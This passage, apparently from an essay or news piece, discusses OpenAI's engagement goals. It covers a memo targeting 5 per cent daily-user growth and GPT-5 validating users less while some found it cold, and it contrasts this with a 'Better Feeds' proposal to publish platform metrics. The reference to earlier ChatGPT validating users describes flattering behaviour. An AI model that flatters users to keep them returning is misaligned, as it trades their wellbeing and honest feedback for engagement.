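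OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told reporters that the company builds ChatGPT to help people thrive, and that it pays attention to whether users return because returning shows that they find it useful. Kleinberg and colleagues object to inferring what people want from what they do in this way.

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and which outside experts judged safer, but some people found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The goal gave teams a reason to prefer whatever brought people back, though it doesn't show that OpenAI would accept harm to reach it. The public learned of the goal from reporters, whereas *Better Feeds*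 would require platforms to publish the metrics they use to judge the teams that design recommenders.
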